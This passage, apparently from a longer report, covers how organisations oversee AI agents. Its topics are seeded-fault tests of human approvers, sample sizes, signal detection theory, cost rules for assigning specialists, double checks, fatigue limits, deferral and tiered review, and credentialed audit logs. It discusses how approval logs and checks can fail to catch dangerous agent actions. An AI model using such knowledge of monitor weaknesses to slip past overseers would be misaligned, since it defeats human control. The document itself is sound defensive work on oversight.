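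The airport's scores also became less reliable over time. When screeners detected fewer than 90 per cent of projections on average, about 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups but too low for decisions about one person's job. A reliability of 0.9 required an average of 481 projections per screener over the whole study, and 728 in the last six months, when no screener saw that many. By then, most screeners scored so highly that the test could hardly distinguish them. They may have become more skilled or begun to recognise the images.

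Buser and colleagues therefore advise airports to replace images that nearly everyone detects. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) also recommends a large library of items that represent the threats screeners have to find. The shop would need a similar library of faults, because engineers who have seen the missing receipt once will look for it next time.

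### Seeded faults for AI agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends testing the people who oversee AI agents. An organisation can insert invented failures, outputs it knows to be bad, or replays of past near misses into the stream of requests, and measure how many the overseers catch.

If an organisation tests overseers with an invented fault, it already knows the right answer. For a past case, Reid and colleagues suggest that reviewers first establish the right answer with enough time and resources. The organisation can then compare the reviewers' findings with what overseers catch at their normal workload. If unhurried reviewers find 18 of 20 faults and the overseers on duty find 9, most of the faults can evidently be found, and the organisation should examine the workload before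 it blames the overseers' knowledge.

Reid and colleagues also want organisations to track the detection rate for seeded faults, the number of approvals per hour and the time spent on each approval. When the workload exceeds a set limit, they recommend slowing the system, pausing less important agents or adding reviewers. They don't specify how many faults to seed or what detection rate is good enough.

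*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) points out that whether an action is risky is partly subjective, while in areas such as bank fraud the truth eventually becomes known. The shop should therefore plant actions that are clearly wrong to anyone who knows the facts, such as a change that charges customers twice. If experienced engineers disagree about a request, a refusal may only show that the overseer is more cautious than the person who designed the test.

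The faults should also include omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study in which researchers planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had doctors review them. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, and were about as likely to catch missing information as false statements. Language models that check other models' work are worse at catching missing information than false statements. If the shop uses such a model to filter requests, many of the faults that reach the overseer will probably be omissions.

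### How many faults a test needs

Suppose the shop wants to be confident that an engineer catches at least 90 per cent of bad actions. An engineer who catches exactly 90 per cent has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 chance of catching two faults in a row, and a 0.9ⁿ chance of catching n in a row. This chance is 5.2 per cent for 28 faults and 4.7 per cent for 29. An engineer with a lower catch rate would be even less likely to catch all 29.

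If an engineer catches 29 faults out of 29, the shop can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the catch rate is at least 90 per cent. More generally, for a minimum catch rate c, the test needs the smallest whole number n for which

cⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln c.

For high catch rates, the number of faults needed, n, is roughly 3 divided by the highest acceptable miss rate if the overseer must catch every fault. The test can also allow a miss, but then it needs more faults.

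| Minimum catch rate | Faults needed, no misses | Faults needed, one miss allowed | Ordinary requests with as many bad actions as the no-miss test, if 1% are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | About 2,900 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | About 5,900 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | About 29,900 |

The last column shows why the shop can't just wait for the agent to make mistakes. An engineer who handles 20 requests a day would need 145 working days to see 29 bad actions by the agent, and the shop would have to find out afterwards which actions were bad. If 4 per cent of requests were seeded faults, as in the busiest airport schemes, the engineer would see 29 faults in 725 requests, or about 36 working days.

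Most engineers who are good enough would fail this test, since one with a true catch rate of 95 per cent has only a 23 per cent chance of catching all 29 faults. If an engineer catches 28, their true rate may still be above 90 per cent, but it could be as low as about 85 per cent. The shop could extend the test to 46 faults and allow one miss, as long as it sets this rule in advance.

Repeated attempts would weaken the test. An engineer with a catch rate of 90 per cent has a 4.7 per cent chance of passing a single attempt by luck, but a 38 per cent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The 95 per cent also isn't the probability that an engineer who passed is good enough, which depends on how many of the engineers who took the test were good enough.

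The calculation assumes that the faults are independent and are representative of those the engineer will meet. Twenty-nine versions of the same missing receipt would test little more than one fault would. A mixed test can also be misleading. If 25 faults are obvious and four are subtle, an engineer who would catch a subtle fault only half the time has about a 6 per cent chance of catching all four. A shop that wants to know whether someone can judge changes to payment code should therefore use 29 different faults in payment code, and test database deletions separately.

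These numbers are lower than the airport's because the shop only needs to know whether one engineer meets a minimum standard, and perfect scores are unusually informative about that. The airport needed hundreds of projections to tell similar screeners apart.

### Counting false refusals

An engineer who refused every request would pass this test, so the shop also has to measure the false refusal rate, which is the share of known good proposals that an engineer refuses. It could replay past changes that worked, including some that look alarming. If an engineer refuses 10 of 200 such proposals, the observed rate is 5 per cent, and the true rate is probably between 3 and 9 per cent.

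Catch rate alone can make one overseer look much more competent than another, because it leaves out the good actions each wrongly refuses. For example, an engineer called Asha might catch 90 per cent of bad actions and refuse 20 per cent of good ones, while another, Ben, catches 70 per cent and refuses 5 per cent. If 10 of every 1,000 requests are bad, Asha stops nine of them and wrongly refuses 198 good ones, while Ben stops seven and wrongly refuses about 50.

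Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such decisions, separates two things that affect both rates. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell bad actions from good ones. The criterion is how much suspicion they need before they refuse. The theory assumes that good and bad actions produce two overlapping bell curves of suspicion, and it measures sensitivity as the distance between their centres:

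d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate).

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 90 per cent becomes 1.28. Asha's sensitivity is 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12, and Ben's is 0.52 + 1.64 = 2.16. They are almost equally good at telling the actions apart, but Asha refuses more readily. Training in payment code might help both, but if the shop only wants Ben to catch more faults, it could ask him to refuse when in doubt.

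Airport screeners' scores usually don't include a false-alarm rate. The system that Buser and colleagues studied counted how many ordinary bags screeners rejected, but many of those bags did break a rule, for example by containing too much liquid. The researchers therefore could not calculate how often screeners raised a false alarm.

### Why rare faults are easier to miss

Even a test that measures both rates can overstate vigilance if it contains far more faults than ordinary work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe tested this with breast X-rays in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 X-rays with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an American hospital. About 1 per cent of the X-rays the radiologists read in that period showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 X-rays, half of which showed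 cancer, in a single session.

The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers during normal work and 12 per cent of the same cancers in the session. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic. If the shop's engineers behaved similarly, someone who missed one fault in eight in an exam might miss nearly one in three at work.

The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists knew that the session was an experiment and that no patient depended on it, although Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful in the session. Rarity may not be the whole explanation either. The false alarm rate was 20 per cent in the clinic and 27 per cent in the session, a difference that could be chance. If only the radiologists' criterion had changed, signal detection theory would predict about 10 per cent in the clinic, so they may also have been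 worse at telling the X-rays apart during normal work.

Across many studies, however, the criterion changes most. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for rare or common targets. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before they reported one, but their sensitivity didn't change consistently. Professionals were not clearly less affected than novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect may be exaggerated.

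Feedback after every decision made people more reluctant to report rare targets, probably because it kept confirming that there was nothing to find. Feedback that makes faults seem common has the opposite effect. In an experiment reported in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026), people classified images of blood cells on a medical website. Abnormal cells always made up 20 per cent of the real task, but people missed fewer of them when the practice images with known answers contained a balanced mix of normal and abnormal cells.

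Seeded faults can therefore improve vigilance as well as measure it, but the benefit may be mostly limited to the kind of fault seeded. In the last of four experiments in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for two rare letters, and the researchers added trials that mostly contained one of them. In the real trials, detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 per cent. Detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 per cent, which could be due to chance. An overseer tested mostly with seeded payment faults may become better at finding payment faults but hardly any better at noticing a leak of customers' data.

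Adding many faults can also make people refuse too much. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, Chen and Howe (2016) raised the share of images with a target from 4 to 44 per cent. In their more realistic experiment, hits and false alarms both rose, and there was no convincing evidence that people had become better at telling images with a target from those without. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier experiment in which short bursts of frequent targets also increased both hits and false alarms.

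All of these experiments involved searching images, which is a different task from reading a code change. But the programmers in Dissanayake's experiment also caught more silent defects just after an obvious failure, so expectation probably matters in reading code too.

The shop could reduce the problem by seeding faults at a low rate for months instead of testing engineers in one intensive week. It should reveal each seeded fault after the engineer decides, so that an engineer who missed it can learn. It also has to make clear that a request that isn't a test may still be bad. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners may assume a bag is safe once they see a message that it contains no projection.

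If the shop keeps seeding faults at the same rate after the test, the measured catch rate reflects the engineer's actual working conditions. If it stops, the engineer will soon get used to seeing almost no faults. Chen and Howe note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen decisions, which would take less than a week for an engineer with 20 requests a day.

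## A rule for assigning overseers to actions

Once the online shop has sorted the agent's actions into classes and tested its engineers, it has to choose how competent the overseer for each class must be and how closely they supervise the agent. The table below shows one possible assignment. A generalist is an engineer who has passed a test on routine changes, and a specialist has passed a separate test on one system, such as payments.

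| Action | Risk class | Overseer | Supervision level | If no such person is free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Low | Any engineer | Reviews a sample afterwards | The agent goes ahead |
| Restart a service | Moderate | Generalist | Gets a notification and can step in, but must approve the third restart in a day | The first two go ahead and the third waits |
| Deploy a change to the product pages | Moderate | Generalist | Approves beforehand | The change waits |
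| Deploy a change to payment code | High | Payment specialist | Approves beforehand and watches the release | The change waits, but a generalist may restore the old version |
| Delete a production database | Very high | Database specialist and someone who uses the data | Both approve separately, after a test of the backup | The harness blocks the command |

Deleting data requires two people because the specialist can check the backup but may not know that the accountant still uses the data. A generalist who wants to become a payment specialist could judge payment requests before the specialist sees them, much as a resident treats patients under supervision. The specialist would still decide, and the shop would learn how often the generalist was right.

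The shop needs more than the table to see why it should pay a specialist to review payment code when a generalist is cheaper and easier to find. It also has to compare what each overseer's mistakes would cost.

### The expected cost of each overseer

An overseer can approve a bad action or refuse a good one. Adding the average cost of both mistakes to the cost of the review gives

expected cost = p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fD + c,

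where

- p is the chance that a proposed action is bad
- s is the overseer's catch rate
- H is the harm a bad action does if it runs
- f is the overseer's false refusal rate
- D is the cost of blocking a good action, such as the sales lost while a fault remains
- c is the cost of the review, which is mostly the overseer's time.

Suppose that 1 per cent of proposed changes are bad and that blocking a good one costs $200. The generalist catches 60 per cent of bad changes, refuses 5 per cent of good ones and costs $5 per review. The specialist catches 90 per cent, refuses 3 per cent and costs $60. All these numbers are invented. If a bad change does $50,000 of harm, the expected costs per request are:

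- generalist: 0.01 × 0.4 × $50,000 + 0.99 × 0.05 × $200 + $5 = $200 + $9.90 + $5, or about $215
- specialist: 0.01 × 0.1 × $50,000 + 0.99 × 0.03 × $200 + $60 = $50 + $5.94 + $60, or about $116.

The specialist's time costs 12 times as much, but the shop saves about $99 per request. For a harm of H dollars, each request costs 0.004H + $14.90 with the generalist and 0.001H + $65.94 with the specialist. These costs are equal when H is about $17,000, so the specialist is worth using when the harm is greater than that.

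The shop could also let every change through, at a cost of pH, or refuse every change, at a cost of (1 − p)D.

| Harm of a bad change | No review | Generalist | Specialist | Refuse everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | **$10** | $19 | $67 | $198 |
| $10,000 | $100 | **$55** | $76 | $198 |
| $50,000 | $500 | $215 | **$116** | $198 |
| $200,000 | $2,000 | $815 | $266 | **$198** |

With these numbers, prior approval isn't worth its cost if a bad action does less than about $2,500 of harm, so the agent may restart a service without approval. At $50,000 of harm, relying on the generalist costs more than refusing every change. Above about $132,000, even the specialist is not good enough, and the shop should first make the change safer, for example by releasing it to a few customers.

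The shop can only estimate p, and the amount of harm above which the specialist is worth using depends heavily on it. That threshold would be about $170,000 if one change in 1,000 were bad instead of one in 100, and about $1,700 if one in ten were bad.

The catch rates also have to come from ordinary work, because the radiologists in the breast X-ray experiment missed far more cancers there than in a test session. If the specialist's 90 per cent came from an exam and they caught only 70 per cent at work, their expected cost when the harm is $50,000 would be $216, about the same as the generalist's.

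Great harm alone doesn't justify a specialist. Suppose a mistaken deletion would cost $1 million, but the mistake is so obvious that the generalist would catch it 99 per cent of the time and the specialist 99.5 per cent. With the other numbers unchanged, the generalist would cost about $115 and the specialist $116. The specialist saves the shop far more on payment code, where the possible harm is a twentieth as large but the faults are harder to see.

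### Why a second signature may add little

Instead of paying for a specialist, the shop could ask two generalists and block the change if either refuses. If their mistakes were independent, both would miss a bad change 16 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they would catch 84 per cent of bad changes. They would also refuse 9.75 per cent of good changes. For a harm of $50,000, the expected cost would be about $109, slightly less than with the specialist.

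If the two generalists always made the same mistakes, the second would catch nothing the first missed. The cost would be $220, the cost of using one generalist plus $5 for the second review.

Engineers who assess the safety of nuclear power plants have a formula for cases between these extremes. It comes from a 1983 handbook on human error and gives the chance that a second person fails when the first already has:

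chance of a second failure = a + (1 − a)k.

Here k is how often the second person would fail if the two failed independently, and a is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1. The handbook uses five levels of dependence. The table applies them to the two generalists, with the same dependence for false refusals.

| Degree of dependence | Chance that the second also misses | Joint catch rate | Expected cost |
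|---|---|---|---|
| None (0%) | 40% | 84% | $109 |
| Low (5%) | 43% | 83% | $115 |
| Moderate (14%) | 49% | 81% | $125 |
| High (50%) | 70% | 72% | $165 |
| Complete (100%) | 100% | 60% | $220 |

The specialist is the cheaper choice once dependence exceeds about 6 per cent. *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H* (Whaley and Kelly, 2012) describes an American method for nuclear plants that assumes at least moderate dependence for a second checker and at least high for a third, unless the analyst can justify less. The rule is meant for checkers who stand beside the operator, especially if they know and trust the operator.

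These percentages are only rough guides. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the handbook documented no basis for them. They estimated dependence from the mistakes of students who operated a simulated reactor, and their eight example estimates ranged from 20 to 100 per cent. Each estimate relies on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. The same student made both mistakes in each double failure, so the figures may not apply to two overseers.

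More direct evidence comes from hospitals, many of which require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) tested this in a simulation and found that pairs of nurses detected more errors than single nurses but still missed many.

In practice, double checks are often less independent than the rules intend. In the study *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but the second nurse checked only 36 of them (1 per cent) independently. For 92.5 per cent of them, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

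Where the rules required a double check, doses that received one were not significantly less likely to involve an error (odds ratio 0.89, interval 0.65 to 1.21). Only 231 of these doses had no complete check, so the study can't rule out a useful benefit. Where double checks were optional, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower when nurses chose to do one. This may be because nurses were more attentive when they chose to check, or because more careful nurses checked more often. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average.

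A researcher who observed children's wards for *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* called the second check "performative at best". The wards lacked the staff and time for it, and some nurses saw no point in checking a familiar dose again. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, adds that each nurse may rely on the other to be careful and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior one. It advises hospitals to require double checks only in higher-risk situations and to provide enough staff for them.

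The shop could stop the second overseer from seeing the first one's decision, but both can still miss the same faults if they know the same things. Suppose half of all bad deletions have a technical fault and half would destroy data that somebody still needs. A database specialist catches 90 per cent of the first kind and 30 per cent of the second. The accountant catches 30 per cent of the first and 90 per cent of the second, so each catches 60 per cent overall.

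Two such database specialists would together catch 99 per cent of the technical faults but only 51 per cent of the other faults, or 75 per cent overall. A database specialist paired with an accountant would catch 93 per cent of each kind. Both calculations assume that the two people judge each fault independently, so the difference comes entirely from what they know.

Whaley and Kelly similarly argue that new information is the most effective way to correct a shared misunderstanding, and that a different crew or a long delay may not be enough. The second overseer could therefore start from evidence other than the agent's explanation, such as a list of the programs that used the database last month.

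### How many requests one person can judge

The formula treats an overseer's catch rate as fixed, but the rate probably falls as requests accumulate, as it did in Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) describes a similar pattern among people reviewing agents' code, who over time approved more and wrote 28 per cent fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most, which suggests that they were inspecting the code less closely, though they may have had good reason to trust the agents.

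If so, asking a person to approve more actions can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* shows this in a simulation with 125 actions. The simulated reviewer judged the first 25 requests perfectly. After that, the reviewer's reliability fell by two percentage points with each request until it reached 20 per cent. When the reviewer judged all 125 actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent the riskiest 64 per cent of actions to the reviewer and allowed the rest, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through.

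The simulation assumes that fatigue works this way, so it can't show that real reviewers behave like this. The best share of actions to send to a person also depends on how much worse it is to miss a dangerous action than to interrupt someone. The simulation's software did so badly on these difficult actions that, before accounting for fatigue, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send nearly everything to a person. That result depends on the choice to penalize letting through the worst actions 50 times as heavily as a false alarm.

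In American laboratories that examine cells for signs of disease, the law allows one person to examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours. ASCT (2012), a professional body for laboratory staff, quotes the rule in a comment to regulators. Laboratories must not treat this maximum as a target. A supervisor sets a lower limit for anyone whose performance requires it, and reassesses it at least every six months. ASCT notes that the legal limit predates automated screening and asks for more flexibility.

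The shop could set personal limits in a similar way, using seeded faults to find when each engineer's catch rate begins to fall. It should count difficult requests separately, because 10 changes to payment code may tire an engineer more than 50 changes to product pages.

When requests exceed the limit, the shop can slow the agent down, as Reid and colleagues recommend, or reduce what it may do. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal controls on agents, would respond to a surge in requests by narrowing the agent's scope or requiring a second approver. Narrowing the scope should help, but a second approver would double the number of reviews just when overseers are busiest. The proposal would also record the name of the person who gave each approval, which makes careless approvals traceable but doesn't give overseers more time to read the requests.

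### Sending each request to the best-suited person

If specialists can't review everything, the shop has to decide which requests they see. Researchers in machine learning study a similar problem called learning to defer, in which a system learns when to rely on a model and when to pass a case to a person. The basic rule gives each case to whoever is most likely to judge it correctly, but if one person is the best at everything, that person gets every case.

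Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, add limits on each person's workload. Their system uses past decisions to estimate how likely each person is to judge a new case correctly. It then assigns a whole batch of cases together to minimise the total cost of mistakes without exceeding anyone's limit. It can learn from records in which only one person judged each case, which is the kind most employers have. In tests on bank fraud with teams of nine simulated analysts, it reduced the cost of wrong decisions by 8.4 per cent on average.

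Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that the best assignment under such limits has a simple form. Each case x goes to the person or model a with the highest value of

μₐ(x) − λₐ,

where μₐ(x) is the chance that a judges the case correctly and λₐ is a price on a's time. The price goes up when a has too many cases. With two people, one of whom is better at everything but has little time, the better one should take the cases where their advantage is greatest. These may not be the hardest cases, since both people might find those equally difficult.

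A specialist saves the shop about $99 on a change that could do $50,000 of harm, but only $9 on one that could do $20,000. If they have time for only one of the two, they should take the first. The shop could account for the specialist's limited time by adding $50 to the $60 cost of each review, which would raise the threshold for using the specialist from $17,000 of potential harm to about $34,000.

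*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) shows how to base this price on the queue. Its system passes an AI's answer to an expert only if the expected cost of an error exceeds the combined cost of the review and the delay that one more case would add. Suppose each request takes the shop's specialist half an hour and each hour of delay costs $20. A new request with five ahead of it would wait two and a half hours, which costs $50. It would also delay any later requests, so the full price would be somewhat higher.

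The system must estimate the AI's reliability as it runs, but it can tell whether an answer was right only if an expert reviews it. An early run of good answers could therefore make it stop requesting reviews, leaving any overestimate uncorrected. To avoid this, Saketos and colleagues make the system use a lower estimate of the AI's accuracy than the results so far suggest, until experts have reviewed enough answers. In simulations with exam questions, taking account of the queue for experts made no difference when they could answer at once, but became important when cases piled up.

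Two assumptions in their model don't suit the shop. The first is that experts are always right, when real overseers are sometimes wrong. The second is that the system has to accept the AI's answer when the queue is full. For a change to payment code, the harness should instead hold the request until a specialist is free.

Wu and colleagues' method did better than assigning cases at random in tests with simulated and real decision-makers, including one person who classified noisy images. But the method learned immediately whether each decision was correct, whereas the shop might not discover a bad approval for months. *When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also finds that such a system is harder to train with several experts, because it has to learn which of them to trust. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) addresses changes in people's skill and availability.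 A shop with four engineers and a few hundred reviews probably has too little data for any of these methods. It could still use the principle behind them and save each specialist for the requests where they add most.

### Passing difficult cases up a hierarchy

Another way to save specialists' time is to let generalists see every request first and pass on the difficult ones. Kim, Jeong and colleagues built such a system for healthcare in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), although nearly all of its overseers are AI agents. The agents take roles such as nurse, physician and specialist, in up to three tiers. Each rates the risk of a case, states how confident it is and says whether a higher tier should review the case.

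A case can move up a tier if any agent in its current tier requests it or if the tier agrees, but the next tier can send it back. A final agent then combines all the opinions. The system can also request a human clinician, and it often did so when its agents were confident that a case was dangerous, not only when they were unsure.

It did better than the other methods on four of five sets of safety tests. Performance fell most when the researchers removed the first tier, and putting the strongest models there worked almost as well as using them in every tier. But the first tier had three agents in the removal test and the third had only one, so the number of agents may explain part of the difference. In a separate study, feedback from clinicians raised the system's triage accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent. These were test cases, so the results don't show that real patients would be safer.

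The first tier matters because a specialist can't correct a mistake that nobody passes on. Suppose the shop's generalist sends the specialist only the changes the generalist would have refused, and the specialist makes the final decision. At $50,000 of harm, the expected cost is about $239, which is more than the $215 for the generalist alone. The specialist never sees the 40 per cent of bad changes that the generalist misses, and the specialist wrongly approves a tenth of the other bad changes.

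The hierarchy works much better if the generalist refers anything doubtful to the specialist. According to signal detection theory, a generalist who is equally good at telling good changes from bad, but suspicious enough to flag 90 per cent of the bad ones, would also flag about 27 per cent of the good ones. The expected cost would be about $118, only $2 more than if the specialist reviewed everything, and the specialist would see 28 per cent of the requests. Both results assume that the specialist catches the same share of bad changes whether or not the generalist flagged them. The shop should therefore not criticise generalists for asking about changes that turn out to be fine.

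### When no qualified person is free

The shop needs to decide in advance what happens when the right person is asleep, on holiday or at their limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends naming the person or role responsible for each decision, and deciding how requests will reach them, before an agent goes into use. It also advises organisations to state how many cases they expect people to handle, not just a percentage, because 5 per cent of an agent's actions might be two requests a day or 200.

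In most cases, the request should wait. If waiting would be harmful, the shop can look for a smaller action that someone on duty is competent to approve. With the slow checkout page, for example, a generalist could approve a restart at three in the morning and leave the code change for the payment specialist. The shop shouldn't pass the code change to the generalist just because nobody else answered.

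Emergencies are harder because waiting also does harm. If payments have stopped and the shop is losing $100 a minute, waiting 20 minutes for the specialist costs $2,000. With the invented numbers, the specialist's higher catch rate reduces the expected harm from a bad change by only $150. Waiting would be worthwhile only if more than about 13 per cent of the agent's emergency proposals were bad. That is possible, since a failure may put the agent in a situation it has rarely encountered.

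An emergency rule could let a generalist approve actions that are easy to reverse, such as restoring yesterday's version of the code, and require a specialist to review them the next morning. It should not let a generalist approve deleting a database. Any engineer should also be able to pause the agent, since this usually takes less knowledge than approving its next step. But a pause can do damage if the agent is halfway through moving customers' orders, so the shop should test what happens when someone stops it.

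If hurried staff can declare an emergency whenever they like, they will soon use the exception routinely. The shop could instead allow the exception only under a measurable condition, such as five minutes without a successful payment, and end it automatically when payments resume. The agent shouldn't decide whether there is an emergency, for the same reason that it shouldn't choose its own risk class.

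### Actions that nobody available can judge

Sometimes waiting won't help because nobody at the shop is competent to judge the action. For instance, the agent might propose a new way to encrypt customers' card details when none of the engineers understands encryption well enough to find a flaw.

An overseer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones will refuse the same share of both, so s = f. The expected cost is a weighted average of the costs of allowing everything and refusing everything, plus the cost of the review. The cheaper of those two policies is therefore always better than asking this overseer. With p = 0.01 and D = $200, the shop should refuse such actions if a bad one would do more than $19,800 of harm, and could allow them without review if it would do less.

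Before it refuses, the shop can try to turn the proposal into something its staff can judge. It could ask the agent to use a standard encryption library that outside experts have examined, or to split a large change into steps that the engineers can test separately. It could also hire a consultant for a day. If the managers decide to go ahead anyway, they should record that they accepted a risk nobody had assessed, rather than describe an engineer's signature as a check.

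### When a fixed minimum is better

The shop could also skip the calculation and set a fixed minimum qualification, such as letting only a database specialist approve a deletion. Hospitals use entrustment this way. A resident who has not earned permission for an operation may not do it alone, even if such a calculation would favour it on a quiet night.

Fixed minimums suit extreme harms because two risks can have the same expected cost even when only one threatens the business. A 1 per cent chance of losing $50,000 and a 0.01 per cent chance of losing $5 million both have an expected cost of $500, but the shop could survive the first loss and perhaps not the second. The shop is also unlikely to know whether the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, and the expected cost is ten times higher in the first case.

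Rules that say who may approve an action also suit harms that are hard to price. The shop could estimate the sales it would lose if its customers' addresses leaked, but it could not put a price on the harm to a customer hiding from a violent former partner. That customer has not agreed to bear the risk. A manager under pressure could choose a low value for H to avoid waiting for a specialist, but would find it harder to get around a rule about who may approve the action.

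But a fixed minimum can waste a specialist's time on obvious cases, leaving them too busy for the difficult ones, and it doesn't account for fatigue. It also protects the shop only if the qualification reflects how well people catch faults, which years of experience may not.

The two approaches work best together. The shop can set minimums for deletions, customers' personal data and payment code, then use expected cost to choose among the people who meet them and to assign overseers to all other actions. If no qualified person is available for one of these three kinds of action, the agent has to wait, even when going ahead has the lower expected cost.

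## Recording and auditing who may approve what

The online shop can enforce its rule for assigning overseers only if the harness can look up who has qualified to approve what. The shop therefore needs overseer credentials. Each credential records which classes of action a named person may approve, on what evidence, and until what date.

### The fields of a credential

Suppose an engineer called Mara has qualified as the shop's payment specialist. Her credential might contain the following.

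| Field | Mara's credential |
|---|---|
| Person | Mara, who signs in with her staff account and a physical security key |
| Action classes | Changes to payment code, except encryption and database structure |
| Supervision level | Approves alone, beforehand, and watches the release |
| Evidence | Caught 29 of 29 seeded faults in payment code and refused 6 of 200 good changes, all during normal work from March to June |
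| Agent version | Release 4.2, including its model, tools and instructions |
| Issuer | The head of engineering, after two other engineers checked the results |
| Expiry | After 12 months, or after 60 days without a payment review |
| Grounds for withdrawal | Five misses in 20 seeded faults, sharing the security key, or a change of job |

The evidence field should link to the faults and Mara's decisions. If it only contained the word "passed", nobody could later check whether the faults were varied or difficult enough. Naming the issuer makes someone answerable for the decision to trust Mara. Her line manager shouldn't decide alone, because a manager who is short of payment reviewers has a reason to be lenient.

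The agent version is the most awkward field. Testing Mara on 29 seeded faults takes about 36 working days at the rate assumed earlier, so if the supplier updated the agent monthly and every update cancelled her credential, she would hardly ever have a valid one. The shop could instead keep her credential valid for a few weeks after an update, test her on a handful of mistakes typical of the new version, and repeat the whole test only if the new version failed in clearly different ways.

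Withdrawing a credential after five or more misses in a batch of 20 seeded faults separates good overseers from poor ones well in a single batch. An overseer who still catches 90 per cent of faults has about a 4 per cent chance of missing that many, compared with 95 per cent for one whose catch rate has fallen to 60 per cent. But if the shop seeds 20 faults every 25 working days, Mara will face ten batches a year, and even if she still catches 90 per cent of faults, she has a 36 per cent chance of failing at least one batch. The shop should therefore suspend the credential after five misses and start a closer review, then withdraw it permanently only if the review confirms the problem.

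### One approval from request to investigation

At 10:14 on a Tuesday, the agent proposes the correction to the payment service. The harness classifies it as a change to payment code and computes a fingerprint of the command and the changed files, a short string that would change if anyone altered even one line. It then looks for someone on duty who holds a valid credential for this class and agent version and is still under their daily limit. Only Mara qualifies, so she gets the request.

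Mara reads the changed lines, tries the correction on a copy of the payment service and approves it at 10:31. Before releasing the command, the harness checks her credential again, in case someone suspended it in the past 17 minutes. It also computes the fingerprint again, in case the code changed after she read it. Both checks succeed and the correction goes live. The harness then records:

- the action, its risk class and its fingerprint
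- the versions of the agent and of the rules that assigned the class
- Mara's identity and a copy of her credential as it stood at 10:31
- everything the request displayed, and which files she opened
- her decision, her reason and the times
- the result of the deployment.

*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's discussion site Futurium, explains why so much detail is useful with the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be able to prove that a clinician reviewed the case, but not what the clinician saw or which version of the model produced the recommendation.

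Neither the agent nor Mara should be able to edit the record. The harness can include in each entry a fingerprint of the previous one, so that if anyone altered an old entry, it would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. It can also send copies to a system that the shop's engineers don't control.

Six weeks later, customers complain that they never received receipts. An auditor searches for recent changes to the payment service and finds Mara's approval. Her credential was valid, and the code she approved is the code that ran. The approval request had shown 40 passing tests, but none of them covered receipts. The auditor opens the evidence behind the credential and finds that 27 of the 29 seeded faults were wrong calculations and only two were missing steps. Mara had shown that she could find wrong calculations, but the seeded faults had barely tested whether she would notice a missing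 step. The shop should add more missing steps to its library of faults and write a test for receipts.

### What an audit can and can't show

An auditor with this log can see who approved each action, whether they had permission at the time and what information they had. The log doesn't show actions that never went through approval, so the auditor also needs an independent record. The shop's servers keep their own list of deployments. If that list has 412 deployments and the approval log has 409, three changes went live without approval or under the wrong class.

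Nobody can tell from the log what Mara understood. A careful approval and a hasty one produce the same entry, and even if 17 minutes passed before she approved, she may not have spent all of them reviewing. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, the testers approved most of the commands, and a log would have recorded each approval as a valid decision by an authorised person. An organisation's log can therefore be complete and accurate even when its overseers miss almost every dangerous action.

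*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the resulting choice for regulators. Checklists are simple but may miss ineffective oversight, while experiments on how well people oversee a system are more informative but expensive and specific to one setting. An auditor of the shop could combine them by having software check every approval against the credentials, then seeding a few faults of their own. The auditor should choose these faults without telling the managers, who might prefer easy ones. The audit would still show only how well the overseers worked while it was under way, on the kinds of fault the auditor thought of.

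### Hospital privileges

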